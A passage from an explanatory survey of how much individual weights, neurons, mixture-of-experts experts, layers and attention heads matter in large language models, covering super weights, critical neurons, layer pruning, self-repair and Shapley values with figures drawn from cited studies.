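Jin and colleagues' final experiment counts against the inference that low-scoring weights store facts and high-scoring weights hold the ability to use a prompt. They compared unpruned OPT models of different sizes, each trained separately on the same amount of text. Going from 30 to 13 billion parameters reduced closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, while a model with 6.7 billion parameters stayed within that margin on open-book and overriding questions. Recall of facts therefore suffers first as models get smaller, even without pruning. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of parameters a model needs grows with the number of separate facts it stores, whereas one fairly small mechanism can serve many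 tasks that depend on the prompt. If so, pruning lowers closed-book accuracy because fewer weights remain to hold the facts, and the drop is little evidence of where any particular fact was stored.

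## Finding the few weights, neurons and experts a model cannot lose

Pruning experiments remove large sets of low-scoring weights, so they don't show how much any single weight matters. Other researchers have started with the highest-scoring parts of a model and looked for the smallest one whose removal leaves the model unable to write coherent text, which in several models is a single weight.

### How to find a super weight

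Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, gave the name "super weight" to a single weight whose removal destroys a model's ability to generate text. They search for it in the down matrix of each MLP. For token i, entry j of this matrix's output is

Y_ij = Σ_k X_ik W_jk

where X_ik is the activation of neuron k on token i, and W_jk is the weight from neuron k to entry j. In Llama-7B the sum has 11,008 terms. If one activation and the weight on it are both far larger than the rest, their product makes up nearly the whole sum, so Y_ij ≈ X_ik W_jk. A spike in the matrix's input and a spike in its output then identify one weight. The search goes as follows:

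1. Run one prompt through the model and record the largest values entering and leaving every down matrix.
2. Find a layer where both the input and the output have a spike.
3. Read off the position k of the input spike and the position j of the output spike. The candidate is W_jk.
4. Set that weight to zero and run the prompt again.
5. Repeat until the largest activations have mostly gone.

In Llama-7B the spikes occur in layer 2 (counting from zero), at input 7003 and output 3968. Yu and colleagues then measured how much worse the model performs without this super weight. As a control, they kept it and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger.

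| Change to Llama-7B | Mean accuracy, seven tests | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11 | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.14 | 1,211 | 764 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.22 | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight zeroed, its large activation restored | 50.09 | 721 | 476 |

Random guessing would average about 29% on these tests, so the model without its super weight does little better than chance. The largest drop, from 73.5% to 0.5%, is on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage without options to choose from.

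Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined have three or fewer super weights, and Phi-3-mini has the most, with six. All are in down matrices, usually in the first few layers, although one of the four in OLMo-7B is in layer 24. These results are consistent with removing half of a model's weights, because magnitude pruning and Wanda both keep the super weights. A super weight is large and multiplies a very large activation, so both methods rank it near the top.

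### How one weight affects the whole output

Multiplying the super weight by its input produces a massive activation, an entry of the residual stream that can be thousands of times larger than typical entries. Later blocks add to the stream without overwriting it, so the value stays about the same size through the rest of the network. Zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B shrank this activation by 75%.

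The massive activation usually sits on the first token of the text and helps make that token an attention sink, a token that draws much of later tokens' attention although it carries little meaning. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how. Before each attention step, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard size. On the first token, one enormous entry accounts for nearly all of that size, so the other entries shrink and the token's query, key and value vectors are small. Its key still points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which gives it a high attention score.

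A sink seems to be useful because attention weights must add up to one, so a head must attend to something even when it has nothing to contribute at a token. It can then attend to the sink, whose value vector is so small that it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the first token's unusual role to averaging. The first token can attend only to itself, whereas every later token receives a weighted average of several value vectors. Averaging reduces the variance of the later tokens' vectors, so the first token's vector has unusually high variance. In Llama-2-7B, this difference persists through the attention output matrix and opens the gate of one MLP neuron in layer 1, number 7890. Most of that neuron's down-matrix weights are close to zero, but a few are large, including the one to entry 2533 of the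 residual stream. Yu and colleagues, who were studying a different question, had already identified this weight as the super weight of Llama-2-7B.

Li and colleagues tested the explanation by intervening on a token in the middle of the text. When they stopped the token from attending to earlier tokens, it became a new sink. Increasing the variance of its attention output had the same effect, but multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not. This is good evidence that a lack of averaging causes the sink in Llama-2-7B, but it doesn't show that every super weight in every model arises this way.

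Evidence on when these outliers appear in training is older and more limited. Yu and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT that found outlier weights emerging gradually, starting early in pretraining. The outliers are in place by the end of pretraining, since super weights have the same coordinates in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B before and after instruction tuning. Su and colleagues also found the super weight of Llama-2-7B in the same position in LLaVA-V1.5-7B, a model derived from Llama-2-7B that also processes images.

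The outliers are avoidable, however. Li and colleagues trained some models whose attention weights need not add up to one, and others that rescale each head's output to a standard size. Both changes suppressed attention sinks. Models built this way may also lack super weights, but only zeroing weights in them would show whether they do.

The massive activation accounts for only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight of Llama-7B but restored the massive activation in the layer where it first appears, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy by their calculation. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the original model's to two decimal places, which is unlikely to happen by chance. On the other five tests, the recovery is 31%. Perplexity also stayed more than 60 times as high as in the intact model on both kinds of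 text. The super weight contributes to the same output entry on every token, so restoring one activation does not restore its effect on the other tokens.

Removing the super weight shifts the model's probability towards common function words and punctuation. Across 500 LAMBADA prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress function words. The shift could also be a symptom of general damage, since a model that can no longer use the context does best by predicting words that are common in any text.

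### Critical neurons

A search for single weights misses parts that matter only in combination. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of neurons instead. They fed a 30-token passage to a model, added random noise to the input 100 times, and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They then set the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

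All 21 models they tested, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, had such a set. The sets contained 3 to 45 neurons, mostly in down matrices in the first and last layers. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity on WikiText-103 from 10.23 to about 22,400. Gemma-7B's perplexity rose to 6 × 10²¹, an increase of 20 orders of magnitude that the paper's abstract mistakenly links to the 72-billion-parameter model. A model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is at most a few hundred thousand for these models. Gemma-7B's much higher perplexity therefore means that it made wrong predictions with great confidence, not that it lost more knowledge than the other models.

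Models that reach the tenfold threshold can also differ greatly in how damaged they are. "Collapse" is too strong a word for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where reaching the threshold required zeroing 45 neurons and raised perplexity only from 7.4 to 101. Zeroing its 1,000 top-ranked neurons still did not raise perplexity a hundredfold.

Qin and colleagues seem to use "neuron" in a different sense from the MLP neurons described earlier. They treat the up, gate and down matrices as having separate neurons, which suggests that they count each entry of a matrix's output as one. Zeroing a neuron of the down matrix would then remove the joint effect of a whole row of weights (8,192 in Llama-3.2-1B).

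Qin and colleagues' most informative experiment used two small models with four critical neurons each. They zeroed every subset of the four and measured perplexity.

| Neurons zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

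Testing the neurons one at a time would make all four look nearly irrelevant, although the model cannot do without the group. This is an extreme case of the interaction in the two-weight example, where either weight could compensate for the loss of the other. An analyst can therefore infer less from a search for single super weights that finds nothing.

Su and colleagues searched Llama-3.2-1B for activation spikes and found four super weights in layer 1, which connect one MLP neuron to four different entries of the output. The four critical neurons may well be those four entries. The matching count suggests this, but only comparing their coordinates could confirm it. If they are the same, one remaining massive activation would be enough to keep the model working.

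One result counts against equating critical neurons with massive activations. In three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters, zeroing up to 1,000 of the neurons with the largest activations did much less damage than zeroing the critical set. The question remains open, because a neuron with a massive activation on only one token could rank low if activation sizes are averaged over tokens. Qin and colleagues also argue that critical neurons are not just outliers in scale, because the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors as the cause, but it doesn't show that the activations are of ordinary size.

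The damage depends on the size of the change as well as its location. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of seven critical neurons by various factors. Perplexity was 5.54 in the intact model and 5.52 with a factor of 0.8. It rose to 6.09 at 0.5, 2,194 at 0.3 and 3.85 million at zero. Reversing the sign of the activations while keeping their size raised perplexity only to 25.8, so later layers seem to depend more on the size of these activations than on their sign.

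Reducing these seven activations by a fifth has no visible effect, so a saliency score based on gradients or curvature could easily rank the neurons low. Ranking neurons by gradient did fail to find the critical sets in the three large models. Even if deleting a part harms the model, that part may not need to be stored very precisely.

### Super experts

Many recent language models replace the single MLP in each block with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few highest-scoring experts process that token. In such a mixture-of-experts model, a whole expert is the natural unit to prune.

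Su and colleagues call an expert a super expert if it meets three conditions. The largest output of its down matrix must exceed that of 99.5% of the model's experts, that output must be more than a tenth of the maximum across all experts, and the expert must be in a layer where massive activations form. Few experts meet these conditions, and the same ones met them whether the input was web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics or code.

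To measure how much these experts contribute, Su and colleagues skipped them whenever the router selected them. As a control, they skipped the same number of randomly chosen experts in the same layers. In the table below, the first three rows show averages over nine tests, most of them multiple-choice. The last two rows show averages over five tests of science, mathematics and programming, on which the models reason at length before answering.

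| Model | Super experts / all experts | Score, intact | Score, random experts skipped | Score, super experts skipped | Perplexity, intact → super experts skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning off | 3 / 6,144 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 / 1,782 | 60.3 | 60.2 | 43.9 | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 / 256 | 67.8 | 67.7 | 49.4 | 3.84 → 6.23 |
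| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning on | 3 / 6,144 | 69.4 | 69.0 | 4.0 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 / 15,677 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 1.8 | 3.33 → 5.18 |

The two Qwen3 rows concern the same three experts. Skipping them lowers the score by a fifth on one set of tests and removes nearly all of it on the other. Perplexity can badly understate such damage. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose from 3.33 to 5.18, which would look moderate in a pruning study, but the model could no longer solve problems. On mathematics questions it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The attention experiments on Mistral-7B showed a milder version of the same contrast between tests that involve choosing an answer and tests that involve writing one.

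The random control is less convincing for DeepSeek-R1 than for the other models. Five of DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts are "shared" experts, which process every token without being selected by the router. A random draw would mostly pick experts that process a small fraction of tokens, so part of the difference may come from how often the experts are used. A control with shared experts that are not super experts would test this.

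Some experts in the last layers also produce extreme outputs, but too late to create the massive activations that later layers use. As another control, Su and colleagues skipped three of these experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Perplexity rose only from 8.70 to 8.71, so a large output is not enough to make an expert indispensable. When they skipped the three super experts instead, attention to the first token fell by around 90% across layers, which links the damage to the loss of the attention sink.

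Su and colleagues identified one super weight in each of the three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. All three weights lead to the same entry of the residual stream. Zeroing only these weights also made the model produce repetitive, uninformative text.

### How general the finding is

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) of Amazon Web Services repeated the central experiment on ten models. Their main question was whether training only the super weights works, but they first checked that zeroing them does the reported damage. For five models, they used super-weight coordinates they attribute to Yu and colleagues.

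| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Accuracy, ARC-Easy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → too large to compute | 80.3 → 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → too large to compute | 80.8 → 25.1 |

ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The basic finding held in all five models. However, the 2024 directory of super weights doesn't include Llama-3-8B, and it is unclear where the coordinates for that model came from. OLMo-7B kept much of its accuracy, which Subramanian and colleagues attribute to its larger capacity. A simpler explanation may be that they zeroed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for it.

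Subramanian and colleagues had no published coordinates for the super weights in the other five models, so they zeroed the two largest weights in the down matrices instead. Perplexity hardly moved, and accuracy on ARC-Easy changed by less than half a point. They conclude that removing super weights damages only some language models.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it tests only whether the largest weights are super weights. Yu and colleagues had already shown that large weights need not be super weights, by zeroing weights larger than Llama-7B's super weight with little effect. Subramanian and colleagues themselves note that the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are bigger than those in OLMo-1B but harmless to remove. Their second experiment shows that size is a poor way to find super weights. To show that a model has none, they would have had to look for activation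 spikes and zero the weights that cause them.

Other studies did find indispensable parts in three of the five models:

- In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the four super weights that Su and colleagues found through activation spikes led to repetitive, meaningless text.
- In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing the four critical neurons found by Qin and colleagues raised perplexity from 13.4 to 379,000.
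- In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, zeroing 11 critical neurons raised it from 12.4 to 401.

The evidence for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is indirect. Qin and colleagues found three critical neurons in a DeepSeek model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, and fine-tuning left critical neurons in place in the two model families where they checked this. These studies do not settle the question for Gemma-2-9B. Zeroing only two weights was also a weak test in models where several parts can replace one another. The subset experiment suggests that perplexity would barely have changed even if those two weights had been among the four super weights of Llama-3.2-1B.

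The best evidence that some models lack super weights comes from a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), written for the AI company Ceramic. Wesel adapted the code of Yu and colleagues to record activations for every expert in four mixture-of-experts models. All four had activation spikes that pointed to candidate super weights. Zeroing the candidates made only Qwen3 incoherent, and the responsible weights were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. The other three models, including Moonlight, still wrote coherent text and lost little accuracy on 570 exam questions.

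This doesn't contradict the finding that super experts exist in DeepSeek and Mixtral models, because an expert can be indispensable even if no single weight in it is. Wesel also found that, in the models that remained coherent, zeroing the candidates left some spikes at either the input or the output of a down matrix, but not both. Yu and colleagues' search cannot trace such spikes to a weight, so the models may depend on parts that it misses.

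Wesel suggests that mixture-of-experts training spreads influence across experts because it penalises uneven use. Qwen3 applies this penalty over much larger batches of text, which lets its experts specialise more. He didn't test the idea, since that would require training large models under both schemes.

A search must end with zeroing each candidate, because a single prompt can produce far more candidates than a model has super weights. In the blog post, some spikes appeared with the prompt used in the published code but vanished when Wesel averaged activations over 100 varied prompts. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and found 58 positions that produced one of the largest spikes at least once. Only nine did so on every passage, and Yu and colleagues list two super weights for that model.

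The role of super weights in the output is less certain than their existence. Su and colleagues examined the super weights of Llama-3.2-1B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features. The features most closely associated with those weights responded to the marker that ends a text. They infer that a model without its super weights or super experts no longer detects where a text should end, which would explain the endless repetition. Wesel observed the opposite in Qwen3, where the model without its super weights often ended its reply immediately at ordinary settings. He had to make the sampling much more random to get any text.

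## Testing whole layers and attention heads

Researchers have deleted whole transformer blocks with little change in multiple-choice scores, even though a single weight can be indispensable. In a seven-billion-parameter model, each block has about 200 million weights. These studies use "layer" to mean the whole block, including both attention and MLP. How much a layer seems to contribute depends on the test method and the tasks used.

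### Four tests and what they assume

| Test | What happens to the layer | What a small effect means |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting | Its weights return to the random values they had before training | The other trained layers can work with the layer's untrained values |
| Re-randomising | Its weights take fresh random values from the same distribution | The layer's particular values hardly matter, not even the initial ones |
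| Deletion | Its input passes straight to the next layer | The other layers can work without its output |
| Similarity scoring | Nothing changes; the score compares the layer's input with its output | The layer barely turns the residual stream |

Resetting requires a copy of the network from before training. Developers of large language models seldom publish one, so most studies of these models delete layers instead. Deletion works only if a layer's input and output have the same form, as they do in a transformer. Like the replacements that Li and Janson studied, deletion can also pass misleading information to later layers, which adds to the measured damage.

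Similarity scoring involves no intervention. *ShortGPT* (2024) introduced the usual score, Block Influence, which *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) gives as

BI_i = 1 − average over tokens t of [ X_{i,t} · X_{i+1,t} / (‖X_{i,t}‖ ‖X_{i+1,t}‖) ]

Here X_{i,t} is the residual stream for token t as it enters layer i, and X_{i+1,t} is the stream as it leaves. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so a layer that leaves the direction unchanged scores 0.

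The score is a reliable measure of a layer's importance only if a small change in direction has a small effect on the output. This may not hold when a few entries of the stream are much larger than the rest. Suppose a layer turns the vector (100, 1) into (100, −1). Its Block Influence is only 0.0002, but if the answer depends on the sign of the second entry, deleting the layer changes the answer.

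### Critical and ambient layers

The terms "critical" and "ambient" come from Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* They trained image classifiers, then reset or re-randomised one layer at a time without retraining the others. They called a layer ambient if performance hardly dropped and critical otherwise. They set no numerical threshold, because the two groups were easy to tell apart in their results.

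One of their networks had three hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified handwritten digits. Re-randomising any layer reduced its accuracy to chance, but resetting a layer to its starting values did serious damage only in the first layer. Both tests fill the layer with random numbers from the same distribution, so the results must differ because the other layers trained alongside the original random numbers and came to depend on them. An ambient layer may therefore still do necessary work, even though the network works without what that layer learned.

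The pattern is different in residual networks, where each block adds its output to its input, as in a transformer. Most blocks that tolerated resetting also tolerated re-randomising, possibly because the input that bypasses the block dominates the sum. Zhang and colleagues reset blocks one at a time and averaged the error over all blocks except the first in each stage of the network. They also trained new networks with all those blocks either frozen at their initial values or left out. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a larger and harder set.

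| Network and data | Error, intact (%) | One block reset, mean | Blocks frozen from the start | Blocks absent from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

In ResNet-152, resetting one block raised the CIFAR-10 error by only 0.2 points on average. Resetting all the ambient layers together failed, however, so testing layers one at a time does not show which ones can be reset together. Resetting about half of the ambient layers worked much better when the reset blocks alternated with trained ones.

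A network trained without those layers reached 9.23% error on CIFAR-10, less than a point worse than the full ResNet-152, so the joint failure does not show that the task requires them. A trained network can depend on layers that another network, trained for the same task, does not need. On ImageNet, leaving out the same blocks raised the error by nearly ten points, so the number of layers a network needs also depends on how difficult the task is.

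Zhang and colleagues trained their networks without batch normalisation and weight decay, two standard techniques that would have cut ResNet-152's CIFAR-10 error to 4.7%. The contrast between layers was still visible when they retrained some of the networks with both techniques.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each layer's weights had moved during training. In the digit network, neither the average nor the largest movement had any obvious relation to whether the layer tolerated resetting. Measuring this movement is therefore a poor substitute for testing the layer, at least in small networks like this one. They concluded more broadly that counting all of a network's parameters equally is too coarse a way to study generalisation.

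### The claim that deep layers are dispensable

The first claims that large parts of a language model are redundant were about units smaller than layers, such as attention heads. A 2019 paper on attention heads by Voita, Talbot and colleagues is subtitled "Specialized heads do the heavy lifting, the rest can be pruned". In 2024, *ShortGPT* reported that deleting layers could remove about 25% of a model's parameters while keeping up to about 90% of its performance.

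Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, explained why this might work. The final residual stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers:

x_final = x₀ + f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₁) + … + f_{L−1}(x_{L−1})

Deleting a layer removes what it adds to the residual stream and also changes the input to every later layer. If the layer barely changed the stream, those inputs barely change. Deleting a deep layer should also do less harm than deleting an early one, because fewer layers follow it.

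Their method measures the angle between the stream entering each run of n consecutive layers and the stream leaving it, using the last token of each text. It deletes the run with the smallest angle. A short round of fine-tuning on web text then partly corrects the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap.

Gromov and colleagues tested the pruned models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. As they deleted more layers, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped sharply to the level of guessing. The drop came after they deleted about 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Deleting the deepest layers except the last, without computing any angle, worked almost as well after fine-tuning. It worked badly without fine-tuning, so the choice of layers, like the choice of weights, matters less if the network is fine-tuned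 afterwards.

In the same experiments, however, loss on web text rose steadily as more layers were deleted, even where MMLU scores stayed flat. In Llama-2-70B, deleting any number of layers reduced scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test, so the harm was not limited to tasks that require a written answer. MMLU scores held up even when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, but this is weak evidence that written reasoning survives, because the intact model scored only about 43% in that format, against 69% when it answered directly. Gromov and colleagues inferred that deep layers matter less for stored knowledge than for more complicated computations.

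### Mathematics and code after deleting one layer

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have overturned the general form of the claim. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU questions, varying only how the models answered. When they compared the probabilities of the options, accuracy fell mainly after they deleted one of the first few layers. When the model had to write its answer, deleting middle and deep layers also caused large drops. Since the subject matter was the same, the difference must come from how they measured the output.

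On some tasks, removing a single layer can eliminate most of a model's accuracy. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, set all the weights of one layer at a time to zero, which in a residual network has the same effect as deleting the layer. Removing layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B, or layer 15 or 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500, a harder set of mathematics problems, by 60–80% of its original value. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the most damaging removal lowered accuracy by only 10–30%. In both model families, the same layers mattered most before and after instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and training on another model's answers.

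Layers 15 and 18, which are important for mathematics, are near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, so the important layers are not always the deepest. Recall was robust to the loss of any one layer, whereas Jin and colleagues found that closed-book recall was the first ability to fail when they pruned single weights. They didn't test mathematics, so the two studies do not directly conflict, but a model that can still do a task after losing any one layer may fail at it after losing many weights across all layers.

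Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found the same sensitivity in code. They deleted single layers from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Deleting certain layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, while scores for summarising news articles stayed mostly stable. Some layers, including early ones in the Qwen model, were nearly redundant on all these tasks.

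To test whether such drops come from small errors building up as the model writes, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer, before errors could accumulate. Accuracy still fell substantially when they deleted layers near the middle of the Llama model, so the deletions must have damaged the arithmetic itself. Deleting layer 23 of the Qwen model also led to many more mismatched brackets in its code, so the layer that Nepal and colleagues identified through mathematics is not specific to mathematics.

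Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, tested how deleting layers affects the benefit of longer reasoning, using 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. In s1.1-7B, a reasoning model, deleting one layer substantially reduced this benefit, and deleting two removed it. They report inconsistent results for Qwen3-8B. In the introduction, they say it collapsed on AIME after losing one layer, but in the main results, they say it still benefited from longer reasoning after losing one layer and collapsed after losing two or three.

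Other results from the same study support the milder account. With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B solved 43% of the AIME problems in one set of runs and 48% in another with apparently identical settings, averaged over three ways of removing a layer. Neither score is close to a collapse, although the averages could hide a collapse under one of the three methods. The five-point gap also shows how noisy a 30-problem test is.

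Wang, Lyu and colleagues deleted each layer of s1.1-7B in turn and found that almost all of them mattered for long reasoning. Nepal and colleagues had found only a few critical layers in Qwen-2.5-7B, from which s1.1-7B descends. The harder problems and longer answers in the s1.1-7B tests may explain the difference. Deleting a layer could do little harm on short problems but still matter when the model must avoid mistakes over thousands of tokens.

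Pruned models often get stuck in loops, repeating the same text. Wang, Lyu and colleagues counted an answer as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least ten times. In s1.1-7B, the share of looping answers rose from 30% to 83% after they deleted the layer with the lowest Block Influence. Fine-tuning removed the loops but did not restore the model's reasoning, so a pruned model that no longer loops may still be damaged.

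Shrestha and colleagues gave pruned models an unusually good chance to recover by fine-tuning all the remaining weights on GSM8K training questions, using answers that the unpruned model had generated.

| Model | GSM8K, intact (%) | After pruning | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.4 | 2.1 | 65.2 |

Mistral-7B recovered to only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% originally. In a separate experiment, Shrestha and colleagues deleted 25% of the Llama model's layers and fine-tuned it on general instructions. The model kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but at most 63.4% on tests that required a written answer. More training might close the gap. A published Llama model with half its layers removed still did poorly on arithmetic after training on about 94 billion tokens, but its developers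 report better results after further training on mathematics and code.

Multiple-choice accuracy therefore supports only the narrow claim that a model can lose many deep layers and still pick the right option on tests like MMLU. It doesn't justify giving those layers a low weight in an analysis of what the model can do. Their low Block Influence doesn't justify this either, because the score doesn't depend on the task.

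### Attention heads

Individual heads vary in importance as much as layers do. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* scored heads by how strongly they attend to the marker at the start of the text, which often serves as the attention sink. Removing high-scoring heads hardly changed accuracy, while removing low-scoring heads had more variable effects and sometimes lowered it. The high-scoring heads were mostly in deep layers, and what the score meant in early layers depended on the model.

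This fits the explanation of attention sinks in the previous section, since a head that attends almost entirely to the sink produces almost no output, so removing it changes little. Removing the sink itself is far more harmful, possibly because such heads must then attend to other tokens and add unwanted information.

At the other extreme, Song and colleagues found that deleting certain single heads in layer 35 of Qwen3-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 percentage points, while most heads in that layer could be deleted individually with little or no loss. Deleting whole layers lowered accuracy by over 50 points in the worst cases, so a few heads could account for all the damage from deleting a layer. But layer 35 is the model's last, and Gromov and colleagues had already advised against deleting the last layer. Damage there may also disrupt the written form of the answer without affecting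 the reasoning before it, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish such errors from errors in reasoning.

Importance is less concentrated in an older model, the original seven-billion-parameter Llama. Song and colleagues tested heads in layer 8 by having the model retrieve the value paired with a given key. Removing the most important head lowered the score by about five points.

### Later layers can compensate

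Deleting one part of a network at a time measures what the network loses after its other parts have adjusted to the deletion. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer, another could compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might train it to work with parts missing.

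Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured such self-repair for single heads. A head's direct effect is the amount that its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later layer. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the change in the logit. If nothing later responds, that change equals the change in the direct effect. Any difference between them is self-repair:

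self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Replacing its output removes this effect, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so measuring only the change in the logit would miss three fifths of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda ran this test on a million tokens with Pythia-1B and found self-repair in many heads, with similar results in other models. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model predicted the correct token better without the head. So no fixed correction factor can recover a head's direct effect from the damage caused by removing it.

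Some of this repair requires no other head or MLP to change its output. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, which reduces the divisor to S′ and enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

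Suppose the original logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 · 10 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of self-repair. Replacing a head's output with zeros can change the scale especially strongly, which is another reason the choice of replacement affects importance scores.

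Self-repair makes a measurement wrong for some purposes but not others. An engineer who wants to delete only this head needs the 0.2, because that is what the model loses, while a researcher who wants to know what the head does in the intact model needs the 0.5. Neither number predicts the damage if the compensating parts are also missing.

### Interactions and Shapley values

The best set of layers to delete may not include the layers that look least important when tested one at a time. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* gives a small example, measured by perplexity on a collection of books. Deleting layer 27 alone did the least harm, followed by layer 10 and then layer 11. But deleting 10 and 11 together gave a perplexity of 15.428, slightly better than the 15.454 from deleting 27 and 10. Testing every layer again after the first deletion still led to 27 and 10. The 0.2% difference is too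 small to matter in practice, but it shows that retesting after each deletion can still miss the best pair.

Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, are a standard way to divide a joint result among interacting parts. Imagine adding a model's layers one at a time in a random order. A layer's Shapley value is its average contribution at the moment it joins, taken over all possible orders. For two layers A and B, with u for the model's accuracy, the value of A is

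φ_A = ½[u(A only) − u(neither)] + ½[u(both) − u(B only)]

In the table below, accuracy is 80% with both layers and 30% with neither. The columns differ only in the accuracy with a single layer.

| | Either layer is enough | Layers contribute separately | Both layers are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with both | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Accuracy with only A, or only B | 80 | 55 | 30 |
| Accuracy with neither | 30 | 30 | 30 |
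| Loss from deleting one | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Loss from deleting both | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shapley value of each | 25 | 25 | 25 |

When either layer alone is enough, deleting each layer separately, with the other left in place, makes both look worthless, although deleting both loses 50 points. The Shapley value corrects this by giving each layer half the joint loss. But it gives each layer the same 25 points in all three cases, so an engineer cannot use it to judge whether deleting one layer is safe. Anyone who reports Shapley values for pruning should also report the loss from the actual deletion.

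Exact values are out of reach for a real model, because 32 layers have more than four billion possible subsets. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* therefore estimates them as follows:

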